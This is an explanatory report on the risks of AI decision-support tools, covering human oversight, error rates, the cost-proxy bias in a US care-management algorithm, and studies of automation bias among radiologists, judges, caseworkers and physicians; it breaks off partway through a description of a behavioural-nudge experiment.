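# Reducing the risks of AI decision-support tools: human oversight, explanation and limits on use

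## What decision-support tools are and how their advice causes harm

An AI decision-support tool gives a person a score, a ranking, an alert or a recommendation for a decision that the person formally makes. Banks use such tools on loan applications, employers on job applications and hospitals on scans. Police in Durham, England, introduced one in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, while officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. Polish job centres used another from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes both cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The term "decision support" is broad even within medicine, where a list that the US Food and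 Drug Administration (FDA) cites includes computerised reminders, standard sets of orders and support for diagnosis.

The reviewer is the person who sees the tool's output and can accept or reject it, and an override is a decision against the tool's recommendation. Most of these tools do one narrow job. A bad score harms a patient or an applicant only when a person or a rule acts on it, and many of the safeguards focus on that step.

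### Advising, deciding and acting

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. It separates four kinds of task, which *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) lists as information acquisition, analysis, decision selection and action implementation. These tasks suggest three roles for a system. A system advises when it gathers or analyses information, or proposes a choice, and leaves the choice to a person. It decides when its output is final unless somebody intervenes. It acts when it also carries out the choice, for instance by stopping a payment.

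An AI system's role depends much more on how people set it up than on the technology inside it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows this by describing five levels in which the model, software tools and task stay the same and only the user's part changes. At the lowest level, the user plans the work, and the system suggests search queries or summarises a page on request. By the third level, the system draws up the plan and carries it out, and the user can comment, pause it or ask for changes. At the highest level, the user only observes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework, makes a similar distinction. An organisation rates what a system can do, and that rating informs but does not determine what the organisation allows it to do.

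General language models make this distinction more pressing. A benefits officer who asks a chatbot whether an application meets the rules is using a decision-support tool, even if nobody tested the model for benefits work. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) treats language models as advisers whose users may adopt an unsound causal claim without checking it. If the officer's chatbot were connected to the payment system, it could act as well as advise.

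The difference between advising and deciding can be small. A 2016 US law exempted some clinical decision-support software from medical device regulation, and the FDA explains which software is exempt in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA has interpreted one condition of the exemption as covering software that gives health professionals information and options, but no specific directive, and is not intended to replace their judgement. A tool that shows only one option leaves the professional little choice. But according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will now refrain from enforcement when a tool gives one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the tool meets the other conditions.

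A tool's role in practice can also drift from its formal one. EDPS reports that officers in Durham frequently followed the tool's recommendation, and it borrows the word "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person decides under a system's influence. Frequent agreement proves little by itself, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right, so it matters more whether they would have noticed its errors.

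### One case from data to decision and back

Large US health systems have used a commercial tool to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that offers dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is an unusually complete study of the tool because it had the tool's inputs, its scores and the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, enrolled at one academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It cites industry estimates that such tools covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

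The chain starts with the tool's data, a year of insurance claims that included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. Claims record the care people received, so someone who was ill but could not get to a doctor has few claims. Gaps in the data can therefore reflect poverty or distance from a doctor.

The tool used the claims to make a prediction about the coming year, which it turned into a risk score. Predictions go wrong when old patterns stop holding, or when the patients at a new site differ from those in the training data. A tool can also accurately predict the wrong thing, as this one did.

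The next step is how the score is presented. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically. Above the 55th percentile, the patient's primary-care doctor received some context from the records and a prompt to consider enrolment. The score was therefore advice at the lower cut-off and close to a decision at the higher one. Below the 55th percentile, the doctor received no prompt, which a doctor can easily mistake for reassurance.

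A person then makes the decision. Reviewers may rely on a score, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the case themselves, a tendency known as automation bias. They may also lack the time or authority to question the tool. EDPS reports that some local managers in the Polish job centres discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

In the American case, a patient either got the extra care or went without. A wrong refusal is hard to spot afterwards, because a patient who missed the programme and then got worse looks much like any other patient whose illness progressed. The visits, bills and diagnoses then become data for later scores. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes raise spending on primary care, so enrolment could itself increase a patient's costs in the next year's claims. Decisions based on the tool's advice would then affect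 the evidence used to judge the tool.

### Counting the errors

How often a tool errs depends on what one counts. Suppose a hospital runs an alert for a dangerous infection on 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have it, a base rate of 2%. The tool flags 90% of the infected patients and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
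| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 49 alerts for healthy patients are false positives, and the two infected patients without an alert are false negatives. The tool is right about 949 patients out of 1,000, which a sales brochure could fairly call 95% accuracy. But of its 67 alerts only 18 are correct, so a nurse who answers them finds a false alarm nearly three times in four. The arithmetic is:

share of alerts that are correct = (0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27

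False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 49 healthy patients for every infected one, and even a small error rate in such a large group produces many errors. In a ward where 20% of patients had the infection, the same tool, with the same two error rates, would be right in about 82% of its alerts. Test results from one site may therefore be a poor guide to how well the tool will work at another. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because when only 2% of patients are infected, a tool that never gave an alert would be right about 98% of patients but miss every infection.

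The hospital could raise the threshold for an alert and get fewer false alarms, but it would miss more infections. Which error is worse depends on the consequences. A false alarm that leads to an unnecessary blood test is a nuisance, but one that leads to an unnecessary night in a cell is a serious wrong. Whoever chooses the threshold makes that trade-off, and the reviewer who later sees an alert may have had no part in it.

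Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the display gave each of the 67 flagged patients a 27% chance of infection, it would be calibrated for them, since 18 of the 67 are infected. Most of the alarms would still be false, but the nurse would know that. If the display gave 90%, it would badly mislead her. Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. A tool that assigned a 2% risk to all 1,000 patients would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose whom to treat. A tool is also calibrated for a particular outcome, which may not be the one the reviewer cares about.

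### Predicting cost in place of need

The health-care tool was well calibrated for cost, which is the usual test. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, $5,147 against $4,995 at the median score and $35,541 against $34,059 among the top 5%. But when Obermeyer and colleagues made the same comparison for health, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8.

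The problem was the label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict. The programme was for people with complex health needs, and the developers used total medical spending in the following year to represent need. This seemed reasonable because sicker people cost more on average and, as Ziad Obermeyer pointed out in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, cost figures are available in many data sets and need no cleaning. But spending also depends on access to care and on how patients and doctors interact. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients' care. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients, and a more accurate forecast would have done the same.

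To gauge the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions, although the models were fairly similar at identifying costly and sick patients.

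Doctors had a say in which patients entered the programme after the algorithm scored them, but they changed little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%. The paper concludes that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even that may overstate their effect. It reports a p-value of 0.83 for the gap between 19.2% and 18.3%, which gives no good reason to think that the gap was more than chance.

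### The same error at every site

A tool's mistakes can spread further than an official's, because the tool applies the same formula to every case at every site that uses it. If an official misjudges need, a colleague or an appeal panel may well judge differently, although officials share prejudices, so their mistakes are not independent either. A patient who asks for a second opinion at another hospital may get the same score from the same tool. When Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same fault. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a rival product might not have helped, because the industry commonly judged tools by how well they predicted cost, as the Society of Actuaries had done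 for the ten most widely used.

One repair can also correct a repeated error at every site. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a cut of 84%. A training course probably couldn't do as much for thousands of separate officials. But someone has to find the fault first, and that is difficult because companies usually keep such algorithms proprietary and outsiders rarely get the inputs, scores and outcomes together. A doctor looking at one patient's score has almost no chance of seeing a pattern that appears only across thousands of patients.

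Adding human reviewers at the end of the process does not necessarily stop a tool from repeating an error. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but EDPS reports that many let them through without proper review while working under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

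### Safeguards that reduce harm and safeguards that entrench

The usual response to these failures is to add safeguards. One is human oversight, which lets people understand, question, reject or stop a tool's output. Other safeguards explain the tool's recommendations, make it withhold advice in doubtful cases, place legal duties on its provider (the body that develops and supplies it) and its deployer (the body that uses it), or limit where people may use it. For each safeguard, the question is whether it reduces the harm a faulty tool does or entrenches the tool, that is, makes it harder to detect, challenge or withdraw.

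A tool's advice can cause harm in three ways. First, a reviewer's signature or a fluent explanation can make a bad recommendation look like a considered decision. The EDPS argues that organisations treat oversight as a safety net that justifies deploying defective algorithms, and that they may then neglect testing and delay repairs. It cites cases but no measurements, so it is unclear how common this is. Second, decisions that follow the tool's advice feed the records that people later use to judge it, and staff who rely on it may lose the practice they need to notice its mistakes. Third, people can mistake a long record of reviewers approving a tool's output for proof that the tool is reliable. A manager may then cite that record as grounds for dropping the review and letting the tool act on its own. If autonomy is a design decision, as Feng and colleagues hold, the deployer may be able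 to do this by changing how the system is set up, without a better model.

A safeguard can reduce the harm a tool causes each year but increase the total harm by keeping the tool in use for longer. Suppose a benefits tool causes 100 wrongful refusals a year, and the agency using it would have scrapped it after one year. Instead, the agency adds reviewers, who catch 30 of the 100 each year. Reassured, it keeps the tool for three years. At 70 wrongful refusals a year, 210 people wrongly lose benefits, compared with 100 if the agency had scrapped the tool after one year without adding reviewers.

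## What a human reviewer adds to a tool's accuracy

A reviewer can correct a tool's wrong advice, but she can also reject advice that was right. Her effect on accuracy depends on how often she does each and how often the tool is wrong.

Take a decision with two options, such as granting or refusing a loan. Let a be the tool's accuracy, f the share of right advice that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and c the share of wrong advice that she corrects. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision. The final decision is therefore right in two situations. Either the tool was right and the reviewer accepted its advice, which happens in a(1 − f) of all cases, or the tool was wrong and she corrected it, which happens in (1 − a)c of them. Adding the two gives J, the accuracy of tool and reviewer together:

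J = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Without a reviewer the accuracy is a, so review changes it by (1 − a)c − af. Review improves accuracy only if (1 − a)c, the share of decisions the reviewer corrects, exceeds af, the share she changes from right to wrong.

The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases and the reviewer wrongly overrides 5% of its right advice. In 1,000 cases, she overrides 45 of the 900 right recommendations, so she raises accuracy only if she corrects more than 45 of the 100 wrong ones, which means c must exceed 0.45. If the tool were right only 70% of the time, the same reviewer would need to correct only about 12% of its errors. If it were right 99% of the time, it would make 10 errors in 1,000 cases. Even if she caught all 10, she would have to override fewer than 10 of the 990 right recommendations, so f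 would have to stay below about 1%.

In other words, a reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right. Random overrides lower accuracy whenever the tool is right more than half the time. If a tool is 90% accurate, a reviewer who rejects one recommendation in ten at random would lower accuracy to 82%.

One can therefore learn little from the number of overrides alone. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Patient mortality did not change,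 which is reassuring, but deaths are a coarse measure of diagnostic errors. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients differed a great deal, some of these doctors were overriding the tool too often or too rarely.

A reviewer's f and c can also change with the way a tool presents its advice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. A deployer that changes the display may need to measure both rates again.

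### Errors that differ in cost

The formula counts every error equally, but some errors often do more harm than others. The infection alert in the earlier example gave correct results for 949 of 1,000 patients and missed two of the 20 who were infected. Suppose a doctor reviews the patients the alert did not flag and decides to treat 30 of them, of whom one is infected. She has caught one of the two missed infections but changed 29 correct decisions to wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 94.9% to 92.1%. Her review is still worthwhile if missing an infection does more than 29 times as much harm as treating a healthy patient.

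In general, review reduces harm if (1 − a)c times the average harm of the errors it corrects is greater than af times the average harm of the errors it introduces. A reviewer who fixes many trivial mistakes but adds a few grave ones can therefore raise accuracy and still increase total harm.

Some errors do more harm than others, which is a good reason to keep some reviewers who lower average accuracy. But a judge who detains too many people because she is bad at telling who is dangerous can excuse her errors by claiming that she is weighing the risks differently. To evaluate her overrides, researchers have to separate how she weighs the risks from how well she identifies dangerous people.

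The tool may also predict only one of the things the decision depends on. A child-welfare worker deciding whether to investigate a family has to consider recent investigations and the agency's resources as well as the child's predicted risk, so she may have a good reason to reject even a perfectly accurate risk score.

### People, AI and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that it can average results from tasks scored in different ways. A positive figure means that people and AI together did better than the baseline.

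| Performance of people with AI | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

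The relevant baseline depends on whether an organization is adding a tool or a reviewer. A hospital that already employs radiologists and is thinking of buying a tool should look at the first row, where people with AI did clearly better than people alone. An agency that already has a tool and wants to add a reviewer as a safeguard needs to know whether the pair beats the tool. The last row is the closest match, and there the combination did worse than AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in ordinary review.

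The results also depended on the kind of task. In decision tasks, the kind that decision-support tools are used for, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the combination did slightly better. Only 34 results concerned creation, so that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

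In two experiments with the same design, people improved on the AI's accuracy only when they were better than it at the task. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. When participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. With bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors (0.17 ÷ 0.27), and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This fits the results, though the experiments did not test it separately.

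These averages poorly predict the results for any particular tool. The results varied enormously, and almost none of the variation came from sampling error. Many participants were students or online workers, and the researchers chose tasks that suited a laboratory. An agency also may not know whether the person or the machine performs better, which it would need to know to pick the better one.

The studies may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether a decision was right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the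 two alone (g = 0.12), while without feedback they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The difference came mainly from experiments that also explained the AI's output, and its interval just includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so something else about them may account for the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, since a reviewer who never learns the outcome can't tell which of her overrides were mistakes.

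The re-analysis covers only the same experiments, so both sets of averages describe AI from before mid-2023. AI has since become much more accurate at many tasks. According to the formula, a more accurate tool leaves reviewers fewer errors to correct and more correct advice they could wrongly override.

### Radiologists and judges who could not match the tool

Some professionals do better than students, but two large studies of experts found that most of them gained little from a good tool or made its results worse.

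Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the image alone, or the image with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own assessments would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

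The radiologists did not get that gain. When they saw the predictions, their assessments moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They reduced accuracy when the AI was uncertain or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was wrong, and a vague prediction could apparently make a radiologist doubt a correct judgement.

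To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and suspects disease, and the AI predicts disease because of the same shadow. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice. In the paper's model, this double counting is why accurate advice can make a decision worse, whereas giving the AI too little weight would only reduce the benefit of its advice.

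It is harder to measure what bail judges add to an algorithm's accuracy, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial. It then recommends release or detention, and the judge decides. Because the city assigned defendants to judges almost at random, and some judges released many more people than others did, the researchers could use the outcomes of those extra releases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

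They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to account for how strict each judge prefers to be. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people. If the algorithm releases the same share as the judge, any remaining difference in misconduct comes from choosing whom to release.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance, which made them close to the random reviewer in the formula. These findings depend on an estimate of what detained defendants would have done if released, but they held up when the researchers changed the estimation method and the definition of misconduct. The city would do better on this measure if it let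 the algorithm decide, but accuracy is only part of the case for keeping a judge.

The successful judges were much like the others in demographics, political affiliation and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an administrator could not have identified them from override rates alone.

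### Information the tool lacks

The difference seems to lie in what the judges knew about a defendant beyond the facts in the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each judge's decisions from those facts alone. The successful judges were more accurate than the model's predictions of their decisions, so the additional information must have helped them. The unsuccessful judges were less accurate than the predictions, so the additional information made their decisions worse.

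A survey suggests that when setting money bail, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the unsuccessful judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The unsuccessful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that event contained almost no information about the next defendant.

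The radiologists' results are further evidence that outside information is valuable. The AI was trained on images and had no access to the patients' histories. When the radiologists saw a history with laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, their assessments came 4% closer to the specialists' standard. This gain was small, but it was larger than the gain they got from the AI, even though the AI was better than most of them at reading the image.

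The most encouraging case involves a fault in a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county introduced the tool in 2016 to help hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject it. The county later discovered that the live system had miscalculated some inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen.

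Workers noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. These choices also looked sensible after investigation, when the agency opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other families in that band. Reports that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker had seen.

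Workers were less good at resisting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 34% of all reports with a mandatory label, and 43% of those labelled by mistake. Unless about 40% of the labels were mistaken, most of the labels they rejected were correct. The share of mistaken labels was probably lower than that, because the displayed scores were usually right or nearly right. The workers were therefore far from a precise filter for the tool's errors, although their rejections may still have been good decisions, because a correctly calculated score can be the wrong guide to a particular family.

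The workers did well with low scores because they could listen to the call and open the county's records, which still showed the history that the tool had lost. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether newer staff would do as well. The study looks back at a single accident, so it cannot show how much each of these conditions contributed. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because a worker can see that a family has a record when the score suggests it has none. She has no such clue when the tool gives the wrong weight to a correctly recorded fact.

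*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which reviewers had no information of their own. The 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American pupils had done in a mathematics test. They could take a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and the two were equally accurate. One group had to submit the recommendation as it stood, while the other could change it. Participants saw the same nine facts about each pupil that the model had used, and nobody told them how accurate their predictions were.

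The option to make changes raised the share of choices in favour of the model by 7 percentage points, from 66%, but made the final predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentile points in the group that could make changes and 17.4 in the group that could not. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they intervened a little less often when a recommendation was badly wrong (60%) than when it was closer to the truth (64%), and their changes to the worst recommendations were smaller. People with real expertise might have done better. Even so, a reviewer of this kind is an odd safeguard, because she makes people more willing to use a tool without improving its results.

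Before appointing a reviewer, a deployer can ask what information she will have that the tool lacks, and whether she will have time to examine it. If she sees only the tool's inputs and its score, she can improve on the tool only by predicting better from the same information, and the experiments give little reason to expect that. She has at least a chance of recognising the cases the tool got wrong if she can also speak to the applicant, examine the patient or consult a separate record. Access to more information is not enough, though, because irrelevant details can mislead her, as they did the judges.

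### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

The doctors in the American care programme, who saw one patient at a time, caught little unfair treatment, though many people hope that a reviewer will catch it even if she cannot improve a tool's overall accuracy.

In a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either was or was not programmed for fairness. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), they were just as likely to follow the advice in both cases. Their review therefore did not protect against a biased system. The fair system reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices brought some bias back into the decisions. In interviews and workshops, they often put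 the company's interests ahead of fairness.

A Danish study is more favourable to reviewers. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the job portal Jobindex handled over 27 months. For each vacancy, an AI system proposed 100 candidates from the portal's database. The recruiters could ignore this list or look through it before starting their own search. They did not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

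The study measures fairness by dividing the proportion of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the proportion of men. A ratio below 1 means that women were less likely than men to hear about a job. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's highest-ranked candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the AI's list and 0.85 for those who consulted it and then did their own search.

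The advantage of people over the AI is fairly large, but the gain from combining them is less certain. The gap between 0.81 and 0.85 is small, and the paper's text reports a larger difference than its table supports. Recruiters also chose when to consult the list, often based on the industry and the difficulty of the vacancy, so the two groups of jobs were not alike. The ratio covers everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job, so it may partly reflect the different occupations of men and women. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex.

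The breakdown by stage is more informative than the totals. For vacancies where recruiters consulted the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top candidates, 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from the list, and 0.88 among the candidates they then found through their own searches. Choosing more carefully from the list removed some of the imbalance, but a recruiter who only reviews the list cannot contact a woman the tool left off it.

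## Why reviewers accept wrong advice, and what reduces it

Automation bias can lead reviewers to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission). For example, a recruiter who never searches beyond the AI's list can make an error of omission.

A reviewer can question a recommendation before she makes an error of commission, but nothing prompts her to take a second look before an error of omission. In the earlier infection-alert example, the tool missed two infected patients among the 933 without an alert, and a nurse had no reason to open any one of those files before another.

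Experts can also miss problems they would have caught alone when an AI tool fails to flag them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% when working alone but only 39% with the prompts. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in an ordinary clinic could be quite different.

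### Four errors in 400 cases

Suppose a reviewer receives 400 recommendations a day and 1% of them, or four, are wrong. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds per case. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 cases. If she picks those at random, she will find an average of about one error every two days, and on about six days out of ten she will find none.

Her attention would understandably fade, because the recommendations are right 99 times out of 100 and a ten-minute check nearly always leads her to the same answer. If she has a backlog, skipping the check is a reasonable risk in any single case, and she may never learn which of the recommendations she accepted were wrong. She could end up approving almost everything without being lazy or naive about computers.

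A more reliable tool would give the reviewer even less reason to expect an error, although there would be far fewer errors to miss. If only 0.1% of the recommendations were wrong, a reviewer making the same 48 daily checks would encounter an error about once in 21 working days.

Reviewers may also fail to notice when a reliable tool stops being reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked through four blocks of cases while the system's reliability declined. Afterwards, only six mentioned the decline unprompted, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust had fallen a little over the four blocks, so some participants may have reacted to the errors without realising the system had changed.

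### How far experts follow wrong advice

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image they saw a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

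| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. The researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI product. The results are therefore less dated than those of most studies of 2023 software, since the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. It is weak evidence of how often radiologists go wrong in practice, where tools make far fewer errors and a patient's health is at stake. The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent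 whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI model that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the AI's estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold.

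In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved to the AI's side of the line. These changes corrected 29 mistakes but overturned 38 correct judgements. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average, with the typical error falling from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. Both can happen because most improvements do not move an estimate across the line, while a small shift in the wrong direction can.

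Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 estimates. In many of the 560, this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Experts who were right and then saw a wrong prediction must therefore have made a harmful change more than 7% of the time. However, no group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 67 changes may have had nothing to do with the advice. A pathologist who estimates 24% one week could easily estimate 26% two weeks later without any help.

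The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. They overturned 19 correct judgements under this time pressure and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with time pressure and 19.4 without. Under time pressure, they also gave the AI's figure more weight in general. More experienced participants relied on it somewhat less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that she has checked.

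### Training and warnings

Many organisations respond to automation bias by teaching staff how AI fails. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

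Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice in three of the six cases. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three cases in which both groups were offered sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores by about 23 points in the other three. The averages also include physicians who never saw the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

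The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect these physicians. It does not show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, and they might have done even worse. For a hospital with 500 doctors, a 20-hour course would take 10,000 hours of their time.

A warning about a particular case could be more useful than a general lesson about AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a nudge that combined ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations, with a numerical accuracy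 rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. The researchers produced each case's rating and colour by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families.

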